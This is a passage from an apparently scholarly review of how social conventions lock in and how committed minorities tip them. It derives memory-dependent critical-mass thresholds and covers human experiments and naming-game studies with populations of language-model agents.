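If a norm takes millions of periods to change, one could object that stochastic stability describes a future nobody will reach. According to *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993), whether this is true depends on who meets whom. Ellison found that in large populations with uniform matching, historical factors largely determine play, so a population stays close to where it started.

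The outcome changes if agents respond only to a few neighbours. Suppose agents stand in a ring, each responds to the current choices of the two agents next to them, and B has twice the payoff of A. An agent then has reason to choose B if at least one neighbour does. If two adjacent agents switch to B by mistake, neither has a reason to switch back, and the agents on either side now have a reason to join them. Such pairs can form anywhere in the ring at the same time, so the wait for a switch to B doesn't grow with the size of the population.

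But agents in this example have no memory of past choices. If each agent instead weighed the last ten choices of each of its two neighbours, it would switch only after seeing seven Bs among those 20 choices. Two isolated mistakes would no longer be enough, so long memory can restore some of the lock-in that local interaction removes.

A second reply to the objection is that errors need not be extremely rare. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, studied a large population in which everyone can meet everyone. The established option pays 1 and the innovation pays 1 + α. If a share x of the population has adopted the innovation, an agent who reconsiders chooses it with probability

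$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(\beta\,[1 - (2+\alpha)x]\big)}.$$

Agents choose the better response more reliably when β is larger. Before anyone has adopted the innovation, an agent chooses it by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^β), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the error rate. These mistakes become more common as the two expected payoffs get closer, unlike errors with a fixed probability.

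Kreindler and Young found that the expected wait for adoption grows exponentially with the number of agents when noise is below a critical level, but stays bounded for any population size when noise is above it. When the initial error rate exceeds about 12% (β = 2), any positive gain α is enough for fast adoption. At an initial error rate of about 5%, adoption takes on the order of 20 to 50 revisions per agent if the gain is large enough. The same results apply if agents make no errors but differ in how much they like each option.

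Small samples make escape even easier. When few people have adopted the innovation, samples that overrepresent them by chance add more adoptions than samples that underrepresent them remove. Kreindler and Young showed that adoption is fast at any level of noise if the innovation meets Sandholm's condition from the previous section, so that one adopter in a sample of k is enough to prompt adoption. Meeting this condition requires a gain above k − 2, which is 100% for samples of three and 800% for samples of ten, but adoption is also fast at smaller gains if there is enough noise.

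The source of the errors determines how far this answers the objection for agents with long memories. Suppose agents know the exact shares and err with a fixed probability. If B's payoff is twice A's, they adopt B only once its share exceeds one third, so errors can start the change only if they occur more than a third of the time. With samples of five, an error rate of 5% is enough, as the example below shows. Longer memory removes the sampling variation that drives this change, but not the errors in Kreindler and Young's main model, which occur even when agents know the exact shares.

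Longer memory also raises the error rate that a convention can survive. Consider a large population with two equally good options, in which each agent follows the majority of its own window. With errors, a small lead is amplified by (1 − 2e)S, where S is the amplification factor from the previous section. If this product is below 1, every lead dies out and no convention can last. The critical error rate is therefore

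$$e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right),$$

which is zero for M = 1, 17% for M = 3, 23% for M = 5, 32% for M = 11 and 44% for M = 101.

Later results cover other patterns of interaction. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) shows that an innovation spreads widely in any network in fewer than 80 revision periods on average if the error rate is at least 5% and the gain is at least 150%. If everyone in the network has the same number of neighbours, a gain above 83% keeps the wait bounded at that error rate. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) extended such bounds to directed networks, in which one person may observe another without being observed in return. All these guarantees require a substantial gain, and an innovation that is only slightly better can still take a very long time to spread.

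The last reply is that a population may contain agents with different memories or rules. Arieli and Young describe a result by the economists Daisuke Oyama, William Sandholm and Olivier Tercieux, who let sample sizes vary between agents. In certain games, the population approaches equilibrium in bounded time if small samples are common enough. Agents with small samples switch first, and their choices then become evidence for the others.

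Some rules avoid the problem by not relying on a record of what others did. Under the best experienced payoff rule, an agent who reconsiders tries the available options and adopts the one that gave the highest payoff. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez (2022) proved in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* that this rule, with some noise, can quickly lead to efficient coordination when one option is best.

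### When a better convention appears

Lock-in is harmful when circumstances change. Suppose that everyone in a large, well-mixed population follows A, which gives a payoff of 1 when two agents match, and a new option B appears that gives a payoff of 2. Mismatches give 0. In each round, every agent observes one random member of the population. It then chooses the best response to its last M observations, except that 5% of the time it chooses the other option by error. Nobody promotes B, so at first agents choose it only by error.

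B is the best response once it makes up more than a third of an agent's window.

| Window M | Bs needed | B's share if only errors introduce it | Share above which B takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | keeps growing | none needed |
| 11 | 4 | stays near 5.2% | about 20% |
| 101 | 34 | stays near 5.0% | about 31% |

With M = 5, a few agents see two errors within their window and switch to B. Their choices make others more likely to see two Bs. B spreads slowly at first, reaching about 10% of choices in the 11th round and 23% in the 20th. It passes half in the 26th round and 90% in the 30th.

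With M = 11, an agent must see four Bs among 11 observations to switch to B, which happens to fewer than one agent in 500 when B's share is 5%. The few who switch soon switch back as they make new observations, so B doesn't spread. Two randomly matched agents continue to earn about 0.9 on average, although they would earn about 1.8 if the population had switched. For that to happen, B would have to reach a fifth of all choices. This becomes extremely unlikely to happen by chance as the population grows, but a persistent minority could bring it about, as the next section explains.

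The relationship between memory length M and lock-in isn't perfectly smooth, because agents count whole observations. With M = 4, an agent still needs two Bs, which is half of its window, so B's share stalls at about 8% even though the window is shorter than five.

Unlimited memory is even worse, because its lag grows with the age of the convention. Longer windows do give agents some protection from noise. When two conventions are equally good and the error rate is 5%, agents with M = 5 depart from the established one 5.1% of the time, compared with 5.0% for agents with M = 101. This difference is too small to justify much lock-in. At an error rate of 15%, the rates are 18% and 15%, so a longer window is more useful when behaviour is noisy. It also helps more in small groups, where chance alone can overturn a convention if agents have short windows.

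A population can escape lock-in even if some of its agents have long windows. If some agents in the example have M = 5 and the rest have M = 101, B still takes over as long as at least about 70% have the short window. The short-memory agents first raise B's share past a third, which gives the long-memory agents enough evidence to follow. If fewer agents have the short window, the long-memory agents hold B's share down, and even the short-memory agents, which could have adapted, stay with A.

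These figures are predictions from a simple model, and the published results above don't test them directly. Wicks and Greenwald calculated where play ends up in the long run, but not how long it takes to get there. The agents in Kreindler and Young's models respond to current choices instead of a stored history. A direct test would let groups with different memory lengths settle on a convention, introduce a better option, and measure how long each group takes to switch.

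## How large a persistent minority must be to overturn a convention

Errors can overturn a convention only if enough of them happen close together. Committed agents don't depend on such a coincidence, because they show the alternative at every meeting and never switch back. The share of committed agents needed depends on how much contrary evidence everyone else must see before switching, and therefore on how long their memories are.

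### The naming-game threshold of 10%

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a two-word version of the minimal naming game. Each agent's list holds A, B or both. Speakers pick a word from their list at random, and if the listener's list also has that word, both agents delete the other word. Everyone starts with A alone, except the committed agents, who only ever say B.

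In a very large population, B takes over once the committed share exceeds 9.8%. As the committed share crosses this threshold, the long-run share of the population that holds only A drops abruptly from about 65% to zero.

In a finite population the minority always wins eventually, so the threshold separates short waits from long ones. Xie and colleagues found that the wait grows exponentially with population size when the minority is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. Doubling the population therefore roughly squares the wait in the first case and adds a fixed amount in the second. Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, said in Rensselaer's *Minority Rules* (2011) that a group below 10% would need a time "comparable to the age of the universe" to reach the majority. That applies to large populations. In a group of 20, a minority below the threshold can win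 much sooner through a run of chance meetings.

Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, generalised the rules with two adjustable parameters and still found a threshold with the same two kinds of waiting time.

### A model with a memory window

Centola and colleagues gave agents a memory window instead of a list. In each interaction, a random speaker says the name it has heard most often in its last M turns as a hearer, and the hearer adds that name to its record. At the start, every record is full of A. A share C of the agents ignore their records and always say B.

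In simulations with M = 12, the minority needed 24.2% of the population, more than twice the naming-game figure. Centola and colleagues describe the two models as identical except for the decision rule. Their agents choose the name most likely to match, while agents in the naming game pick at random from the words they know. Another difference is that speakers in the game of Xie and colleagues also update their lists after a success. This cannot explain the higher threshold, because when Mistry and colleagues let only the hearer update in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the threshold fell to about 7%.

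The decision rule determines when an agent starts saying B to others. In the naming game, an agent that hears B once then says it half the time, and if its next exchange also uses B, it forgets A. An agent with M = 12 still says only A after hearing B five times.

### Deriving the threshold

The derivation below is this reference's own, but Wyse and Foxall already published the equation in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), where they analysed the same model with differential equations.

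Let x be the share of all spoken names that are B. In a large, well-mixed population, each name in an agent's window is B with probability x. Let f(x) be the chance that most of the M names are B, with a coin flip for ties:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k>M/2}\binom{M}{k}x^k(1-x)^{M-k} \;+\; \tfrac12\,P(\text{tie}).$$

Committed agents always say B, and the others say it with probability f(x). If x has stopped changing, then

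$$x = C + (1-C)\,f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{x-f(x)}{1-f(x)}.$$

The second form gives the committed share that would hold B at any given level x. At the start only committed agents say B, so x begins at C. It then rises as others switch, until it reaches a level that C can only just sustain. If C is larger than the right-hand side at every x between 0 and 1/2, there is no such level and B takes over. The critical mass is therefore

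$$C^{*} = \max_{0\le x\le 1/2}\;\frac{x-f(x)}{1-f(x)}.$$

With M = 1, an agent repeats the last name it heard, so f(x) = x and the critical mass is zero. Any committed minority wins, because its members convert others but never switch themselves. With a minority of 1%, the remaining share of A halves about every 69 observations per agent.

M = 3 is the smallest window with a real threshold. A majority of B means two or three Bs, so f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Then

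$$x-f = x(1-x)(1-2x), \qquad 1-f = (1-x)^2(1+2x),$$

and dividing one by the other gives

$$C = \frac{x(1-2x)}{(1-x)(1+2x)} = \frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad u = x(1-2x).$$

This rises with u, and u is largest at x = 1/4, where it equals 1/8. The critical mass is therefore (1/8)/(9/8) = 1/9, or 11.1%.

A committed share of 10% is slightly too small to overturn the convention. Setting C = 1/10 gives x = 1/6 or x = 1/3. B's share of names rises from 10% to one sixth and stops there, with 7.4% of the uncommitted agents saying B at any moment. If chance ever pushed B's share above one third, B would go on to win.

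The table gives the results for longer windows next to the simulations by Centola and colleagues.

| Window M | Critical mass C* | B's share of names at that point | Published simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | | |
| 3 or 4 | 11.1% | 25% | above 10% (M = 4) |
| 5 or 6 | 16.5% | 28% | |
| 7 or 8 | 19.9% | 29% | |
| 9 or 10 | 22.3% | 31% | |
| 11 or 12 | 24.2% | 32% | 24.2% (M = 12) |
| 13 or 14 | 25.7% | 33% | |
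| 99 or 100 | about 39% | 41% | 40% (M = 100) |

Longer memory protects the convention because the minority gains fewer early recruits. If a quarter of all names are B, a window of three contains a majority for B 15.6% of the time, a window of 11 does so 3.4% of the time, and a window of 101 almost never does. At the critical point with M = 3, recruits supply more than half of the Bs that people hear. With M = 100, they supply about a twentieth, so the committed agents must supply nearly all of them.

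As M grows, f(x) approaches zero for every x below one half, and the critical mass slowly approaches 50%. It is 31% for a window of 25 and about 46% for a window of 1,000. In this model, then, no finite memory makes a convention immune to a committed minority, and most of the protection comes from the first dozen or so observations.

Each even window has the same threshold as the odd window one observation shorter, because the coin flip after a tie cancels any benefit from the extra observation. If agents instead keep their current name after a tie, as those of Shymanski and colleagues do, an agent with M = 2 switches only after hearing two contrary names in a row. The same kind of calculation then gives a critical mass of 13.4% instead of zero. *Social consensus and tipping points with opinion inertia* (2014) examines related models in which an agent switches after a set number of encounters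 with the other opinion. How agents treat ambiguous evidence can therefore matter as much as a few extra observations in the window.

### How long the minority has to persist

The equation describes a very large population with unlimited time. Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with M = 12 and found that the outcome after 1,000 rounds changed sharply between committed shares of 24.1% and 24.2%. The equation gives 24.19%. Over shorter periods the threshold was blurred:

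- After 20 rounds, even a committed half of the population had not converted everyone else.
- After 45 rounds, most minorities above the threshold had won, but those between 25% and 30% were not certain to have done so.
- After 100 rounds, nearly every minority above the threshold had achieved widespread adoption.

Minorities just above the threshold overturn a convention slowly because B's share has to pass through a range in which it barely grows. With M = 3 again, and assuming for simplicity that all agents replace their whole windows at each step, a committed share of 15% brings B past half of all names in nine steps. With 12%, it takes 25 steps, and B spends most of them between 20% and 35%, so the minority would seem to have failed to anyone who stopped watching halfway.

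A longer window increases this delay because each step requires more observations. In 1,000 rounds, an agent can refill a window of 12 more than 80 times but a window of 100 only about ten times. This may be why the minority needed to be 40% rather than 39% in the published simulation at M = 100. When the minority can't persist indefinitely, long memory therefore protects a convention both by raising the share required and by lengthening the time needed to overturn it.

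With more time, whether a minority overturns a convention may no longer depend on its size. Shymanski and colleagues, whose committed agents move around a network, found that in many configurations the whole population always adopted the minority's behaviour eventually, so they measured how long it took instead.

Population size matters less. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold of 24.2% for populations from 1,000 to 100,000. The threshold is less exact in small groups, because chance has more effect and the minority must be a whole number of people. In a group of 20, for example, four committed members make up 20% and five make up 25%, with no possible share in between.

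### The experiment with people

Before 2018, proposed thresholds ranged from 10% in the naming game to the 30% or 40% suggested by qualitative studies of women in leadership roles. Observational studies couldn't show which was closer, because they can't vary the size of the minority while holding the rest of the group fixed. Centola and colleagues did this with 194 people recruited on the web and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30.

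The groups played the same face-naming game as in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, but players gained $0.10 for a match and lost $0.10 for a mismatch. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates working for the researchers all switched to a different one and kept typing it until the end. Participants couldn't tell who the confederates were. The alternative was an ordinary name, such as "Mary", that had often become the convention in earlier studies, so it was no harder to adopt than the old one.

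The groups came in five pairs, with both groups in a pair the same size. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and 25% or more of the other.

| Confederates' share of the group | Uncommitted members using the new name at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (five groups) | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
| 31% | 100% |

The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the failed one. The difference between the two sets of groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but ten groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely. The experiment lasted about 45 rounds on average, and the model predicts a blurred boundary between 20% and 30% for groups of this size over that time.

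These results count strongly against a 10% threshold in this setting. They also match the critical mass of about a quarter that Centola and colleagues had predicted using M = 12, a memory length they estimated from earlier naming experiments before running this one. When they fitted memory length again to the new data, values of 9 to 13 fit well, and they found no significant difference from the earlier participants.

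But the experiment tested the threshold without varying how much participants could remember, so it doesn't show how memory affects the threshold. The researchers inferred a single range of memory lengths for everybody from participants' choices, and as far as anyone knows, all ten groups had roughly the same memory. The same range also fits the outcomes, because in their simulations thresholds between 21% and 25% correspond to memory windows of about 9 to 13. That agreement is reassuring, but it covers only one point on the curve relating memory to critical mass.

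Other combinations of memory and preference could produce a similar threshold. If people remember only four names but slightly prefer the established one, they stay with it after a tie and switch only when at least three of the four are B. The equation then gives a critical mass of 27.5%. An experiment with ten small groups over 45 rounds could hardly distinguish this from 24.2%.

A direct test would change how much people can recall, for example by showing participants a running count of the last 100 names their partners had used. If participants relied on this count, the critical mass should rise to about 39%. A minority of 31%, which won everyone over in the original experiment, should then fail.

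### When one convention is better

So far neither name has been worth more than the other. If A instead pays r times as much as B, an agent chooses B only when B's share of its window exceeds r/(1 + r). That is one third if B is worth twice as much as A, and two thirds if A is worth twice as much as B. Substituting the new requirement into f(x) gives these thresholds:

| Value of the established convention A | Critical mass, M = 12 | Critical mass, M = 100 |
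|---|---|---|
| Half that of B | 9.8% | about 23% |
| Equal to B | 24.2% | about 39% |
| Twice that of B | 43% | about 56% |

The first row matches the simulations by Centola and colleagues, in which a minority of less than 10% was enough when the alternative was worth twice as much as the established convention and M = 12. In their simulations, a minority could still win when agents valued the established convention twice as highly as the alternative.

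Centola and colleagues say that agents biased towards the established convention require "only marginally larger group sizes". The equation supports this only for weak preferences. With M = 12, any preference for A of less than 1.4 to 1 raises the critical mass from 24% to 29%, because ties go to A, so an agent needs seven Bs in memory to play B, where six and a coin flip could previously be enough. A two-to-one preference raises it to 43%. With M = 100, the same preference would require the committed group to be a majority, so long memory and a strong preference for the convention can together rule out a takeover by any minority.

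Long memory makes useful reforms harder as well as harmful campaigns. The table shows that even when a new convention is better, about a tenth of the population must promote it for agents with M = 12 to adopt it, and almost a quarter must do so for agents with M = 100.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested the role of payoffs without planting a committed minority. Participants' preferences gradually moved away from the established behaviour, and each participant had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for differing from the others. In 96% of the groups, a model based on individual thresholds correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. A norm can therefore outlast its usefulness because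 people are penalised for deviating, even if nobody has a long memory.

Agents can favour one convention over another without an explicit payoff for doing so. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that, in populations of language-model agents, it took a larger committed minority to overturn a name the model already favoured.

### Is 25% a general threshold?

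In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) reviewed estimates from other settings and reported average tipping points of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, within a range of 10% to 43%.

The averages close to 25% are limited evidence for a common mechanism, because an average over different rules, networks and definitions can fall near a quarter without one. Everall and colleagues note that the literature uses its terms inconsistently and that critical masses and tipping thresholds are not always the same kind of quantity. With equal payoffs, the equation above allows any threshold from zero to one half, depending only on M. Centola and colleagues themselves say they don't expect 25% to be universal.

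The size of the minority required depends partly on how committed its members are. Confederates in the experiment never wavered, but real activists may. According to Baronchelli's *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), thresholds in the naming game range from 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are. *Network resilience* (2020) describes simulations in which commitment can weaken as agents meet opponents or strengthen as they meet allies. The required minority was smaller when commitment was stronger.

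Meeting in groups can have a much larger effect. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), Iacopini and colleagues let several agents interact at once and assumed that a group doesn't always settle on one name even when all its members know it. In one simulation, a single committed individual out of 327, or 0.3% of the population, overturned the convention. This illustrative run used a particular setting of the agents' willingness to agree, so it doesn't show what the threshold usually is.

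The decision rule is also open to doubt. It has agents follow the majority of their last M observations, regardless of order. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a later experiment by Ye and colleagues in which people also showed inertia, repeating their own earlier choices, and followed trends, favouring the option that was gaining ground. Inertia should raise the critical mass. Trend-following should lower it once the minority has visibly begun to grow, and it makes the order of the observations matter as well as their number.

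In *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, James Özden objects to applying the threshold to real social movements, where it can give campaigners false hope that sudden success will soon follow slow progress. The experiment's design supports this caution. Participants had no attachment to the name they abandoned and lost money whenever they failed to match. They also couldn't recognise the confederates, so they couldn't discount what a few determined people kept repeating. The threshold is also a share of names spoken, which equals the share of people only if everyone speaks equally often.

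## Conventions among language-model agents

The thresholds in the previous section are for agents that count the names they have seen and follow the majority. A language-model agent has no such built-in rule, so researchers have to measure how much each part of its record affects its choice.

### Reaching agreement

The most detailed measurements come from *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, which Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published in *Science Advances* in 2025. Each population had 24 agents running the same model. The agents played the naming game with ten letters, for the same payoffs that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used.

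The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions (M = 5), with both players' choices, the payoffs and the agent's total score. The order of the letters changed randomly each time, so that no letter could benefit from its position. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds against a single "Player 2" and never mentioned a population.

Populations of all four models reached general agreement. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations did so by about round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds, and agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

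Ashery and colleagues state that their results are robust to changes in memory length, but their text and tables give no figures for any window other than five in these tests. The study suggests that agreement doesn't require that exact length, but it doesn't show whether a longer window speeds or slows agreement.

### How the agents use their record

To examine individual decisions, the researchers reduced the options to two letters, Q and M. This report writes the second letter as Z because M stands for the memory window. The table shows how Llama 3.1 responded to different records, with the agent's own choice first in each pair and its partner's second.

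| Record, oldest first | Chance of choosing Z next |
|---|---|
| none | 50.8% |
| QQ | 0.3% |
| ZZ | 99.0% |
| QZ | 95.1% |
| ZQ | 0.5% |
| QQ, QQ | 1.1% |
| ZZ, ZZ | 99.9% |
| ZQ, QQ | 0.4% |
| QZ, ZZ | 100.0% |
| QQ, QZ | 93.6% |
| ZZ, ZQ | 15.9% |
| ZQ, QZ | 84.8% |
| QZ, ZQ | 54.9% |

After one interaction, the agent repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Both responses amount to copying the partner's last choice, as the majority rule does when M = 1.

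When an agent has two interactions on record, the latest one still has most of the influence. After QQ and then QZ, the agent's partners have chosen each letter once and three of the four letters on record are Q, yet the agent picks Z 94% of the time. A window of five interactions is therefore an upper limit on how much history an agent can use, and the agent may rely mainly on the last one or two interactions.

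In this game, both agents see each other's choice, so if each copies the last name it saw, a mismatched pair will trade names. A population that followed this rule exactly would keep its initial mixture of names forever, so agreement can only come from agents departing from the rule.

Some of these departures favour Z. If the two letters were interchangeable, swapping them throughout a record would also swap the agent's response. But the agent switches to its partner's latest name 84.8% of the time when that name is Z (after ZQ and then QZ), and only 45.1% of the time when it is Q (after QZ and then ZQ). Two agents, one with each record, would together produce one Z if they always copied their last partner, but at these rates they produce 1.4 on average.

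Agents that start without a bias can develop one as their records grow. Llama 3.1 chose Z 50.8% of the time with an empty record and 48.7% of the time on average over the four possible one-interaction records. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. By the third choice, the average over the eight most likely records was 56.3%. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the two records that contain consecutive failures.

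As more agents choose Z, others see it and succeed with it more often, which increases its lead. All 40 Llama 3.1 populations that chose between these letters settled on Z.

Responses to a single interaction slightly favor Q instead. An agent that said Q and met Z switched 95.1% of the time, while one that said Z and met Q switched 99.5% of the time. If agents remembered only one interaction and kept responding this way, a large population would drift to about 94% Q. This figure is calculated from the table, not observed in an experiment, but Ashery and colleagues also note that predicting the winner from second-round responses would give the wrong result. Memory length may therefore affect which convention wins, as well as how long it lasts.

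The strength of the collective bias differed between models. Llama 3 populations also settled on Z in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36 of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations split 26 to 14, which is weak evidence of bias, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Bias can also come simply from the agents' initial preferences. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred "A" before they had any record, and their populations always settled on it.

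The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, by having it choose between two random strings of characters. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty record and 63.0% of the time on average after one interaction, so a bias can develop from memory without instruction tuning. But instruction tuning may be responsible for much of the copying, since the untuned model repeated the other string only 46.6% of the time after a success with it.

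### Larger groups make the outcome more predictable

A bias of a few percentage points can decide the outcome in a large group even if chance would often outweigh it in a small group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

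Querying a model for every decision would be too expensive in a population of thousands, so the researchers measured each model's response probabilities for every possible record in advance and stored them. Their simulated agents then drew choices from these probabilities. In the study's 2025 preprint, they checked this method on Microsoft's Phi-4 by comparing the stored probabilities with 1,000 live responses to each of 64 records. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for four records, about as many as expected by chance.

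The method becomes much more expensive as memory grows. Each interaction has four possible combinations of choices, so the number of possible records of up to M interactions is

$$\frac{4^{M+1}-1}{3}.$$

That is 1,365 records for M = 5 and about 1.4 million for M = 10. Flint and colleagues kept M at five throughout.

Interaction between agents can amplify an individual preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. In experiments, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in every run. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

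In a small group, a few chance matches early on can give either word a decisive lead. In a large group, chance effects largely cancel out, while the bias in how agents respond to their records pushes the whole population toward the same word. The group size at which the outcome became fully predictable ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Testing one agent, or even a small group, may therefore not reveal which convention a large deployment will adopt.

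For two of the eleven word pairs, large Llama 3.1 populations kept using both words instead of agreeing on one. Flint and colleagues traced this to instability in the conventions. A convention is stable if small deviations from it die out, but for these pairs at least one of the two conventions was unstable, and the population didn't reliably stay with either.

### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They filled every agent's record with one letter, then introduced agents committed to the other. For three of the models, they defined the critical mass as the smallest group that could convert the population within 30 rounds. They counted a population as converted when at least 95% of recent interactions ended in a match.

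The table calls Z the favoured name, because populations settled on it more often.

| Model | Window M | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn Z | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 5 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Pure majority counting gives a critical mass of 16.5% at M = 5. Claude's result of five committed agents in a population of 24 is the closest to this, and is roughly what majority counting would produce. Four agents would make up 16.7% of the population, but a minority so close to the threshold could easily need more than 30 rounds. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 results are much further from the threshold. Llama 2 agents were also relatively poor at counting how often they had played a name, so there is little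 reason to expect them to follow a counting rule.

The 2% result cannot be attributed to the model alone, because the Llama 3 agents had M = 3, for which majority counting predicts a lower threshold of 11.1%. Their population was also twice as large, the time limit was different, and there were three runs instead of ten. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of memory from the effects of the model or the other changes.

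But a shorter window cannot by itself explain why one agent could overturn Q while six were needed to overturn Z, because M was the same in both tests. Bias can explain the difference if agents demand less evidence before switching to a name they favour. Suppose an agent switches once its window contains a certain number of contrary names. Substituting that requirement into the equation from the previous section gives these thresholds:

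| Contrary names needed | Critical mass, M = 3 | Critical mass, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 16.5% |
| 4 | | 39.7% |
| 5 | | 80.0% |

The Llama 3 results fit agents that need two Qs to leave Z but only one Z to leave Q. When one Z is enough, any persistent minority playing Z can eventually win, even a single agent. The Llama 3.1 result also fits, since overturning Z in that population took ten committed agents, and ten is the smallest whole number above 39.7% of 24. I would treat these matches only as an illustration, because the requirements were chosen after seeing the results and the response table shows that the order of observations also matters.

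Still, the calculation shows how strongly a bias can affect the threshold. With M = 5, needing four contrary names instead of three raises the critical mass from 16.5% to 39.7%. Unbiased agents that count majorities need a window of about 100 for the same increase.

The zero in the Llama 3.1 row means that the convention collapsed without any committed agents. Even when all 24 agents had seen nothing but Q, they occasionally tried Z. Those deviations spread, and the population soon switched to Z. A population that began with Z fluctuated slightly but kept its convention. For the other three models, both conventions remained stable when there were no committed agents.

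Later experiments confirm that the critical mass varies widely. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, applied the stored responses from the group-size study to 10,000 agents, again with M = 5. They defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The figures below are medians across word pairs in well-mixed populations, excluding conventions that collapsed on their own.

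| Model | Favoured word established | Other word established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

The first GPT-4o figure almost equals the 16.5% from majority counting, but the results for the other models show that majority counting is not a reliable guide to language-model agents in general. Because all four models had the same memory window, the differences between them must come from how they respond to their records.

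*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human groups, in which the critical mass, or the share of committed members needed to overturn a convention, is 21% to 25%. Researchers could estimate a critical mass for seven of the models, all outside that range. Two tipped at 20%, and five needed at least 30%. In two other models, no minority tested could overturn the convention. Change could still be fast. In one run, six committed agents converted a population of 24 after 162 interactions, or about 14 per agent.

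No published study appears to have varied the memory of language-model agents while a committed minority was present. Passaro and colleagues list their agents' fixed memory length as a limitation. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared memory windows of 2, 5 and 10, but they studied how networks of agents form conventions (see the next section). Shymanski and colleagues combined memory and committed minorities, but their agents followed fixed rules rather than using language models.

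Longer memory may make a convention either more or less stable, depending on how agents use it. It protects the convention if agents switch only when most of the names they remember are contrary. But if they switch after seeing two contrary names, regardless of memory length, lengthening the window from three to five interactions lowers the critical mass from 11.1% to 2.9%, because agents remember old exceptions for longer. If they attend only to the latest interaction or two, extra memory may make little difference. A direct test would give the same model windows of different lengths and attack both conventions, keeping the population size and time limit fixed.

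### Could the results come from training data?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing what their training data contain about coordination games. They showed 14 models the rules from the original prompt and asked each model ten times whether the game resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how play would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted general convergence.

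In their view, disguising the names would not solve this problem, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. A stronger test would use a game that the model could not have seen in training, but that game would also have to be useful for studying human behaviour.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code reduced an agent's list of names after a match, which made repeating the successful name trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli respond that this update is a standard part of the naming game. They add that agreement within pairs doesn't guarantee agreement across a population, since different pairs can settle on different names. The later group-size study also weakens the objection, because its agents could choose either word whatever their record of past interactions,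 and most populations still agreed.

In discussing training data, Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they tested wrongly answered "one opponent" when asked whether the game involved one opponent or a population. A player who expects a single partner has good reason to stick with the first name that works. If all the agents did this rigidly, the population would remain divided.

They also argue that an agent following a memorised script would not abandon an established convention when a minority challenged it. The spontaneous collapse in Llama 3.1 is even harder to explain as a textbook strategy, because the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works.

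I think the reply shows that recognising the game is not enough to explain the results. As the calculation above shows, copying a partner after a failure and repeating a success would leave the mixture of names unchanged. General knowledge of coordination games also does not explain why one model favours Z after two failures while a single agent can overturn another population.

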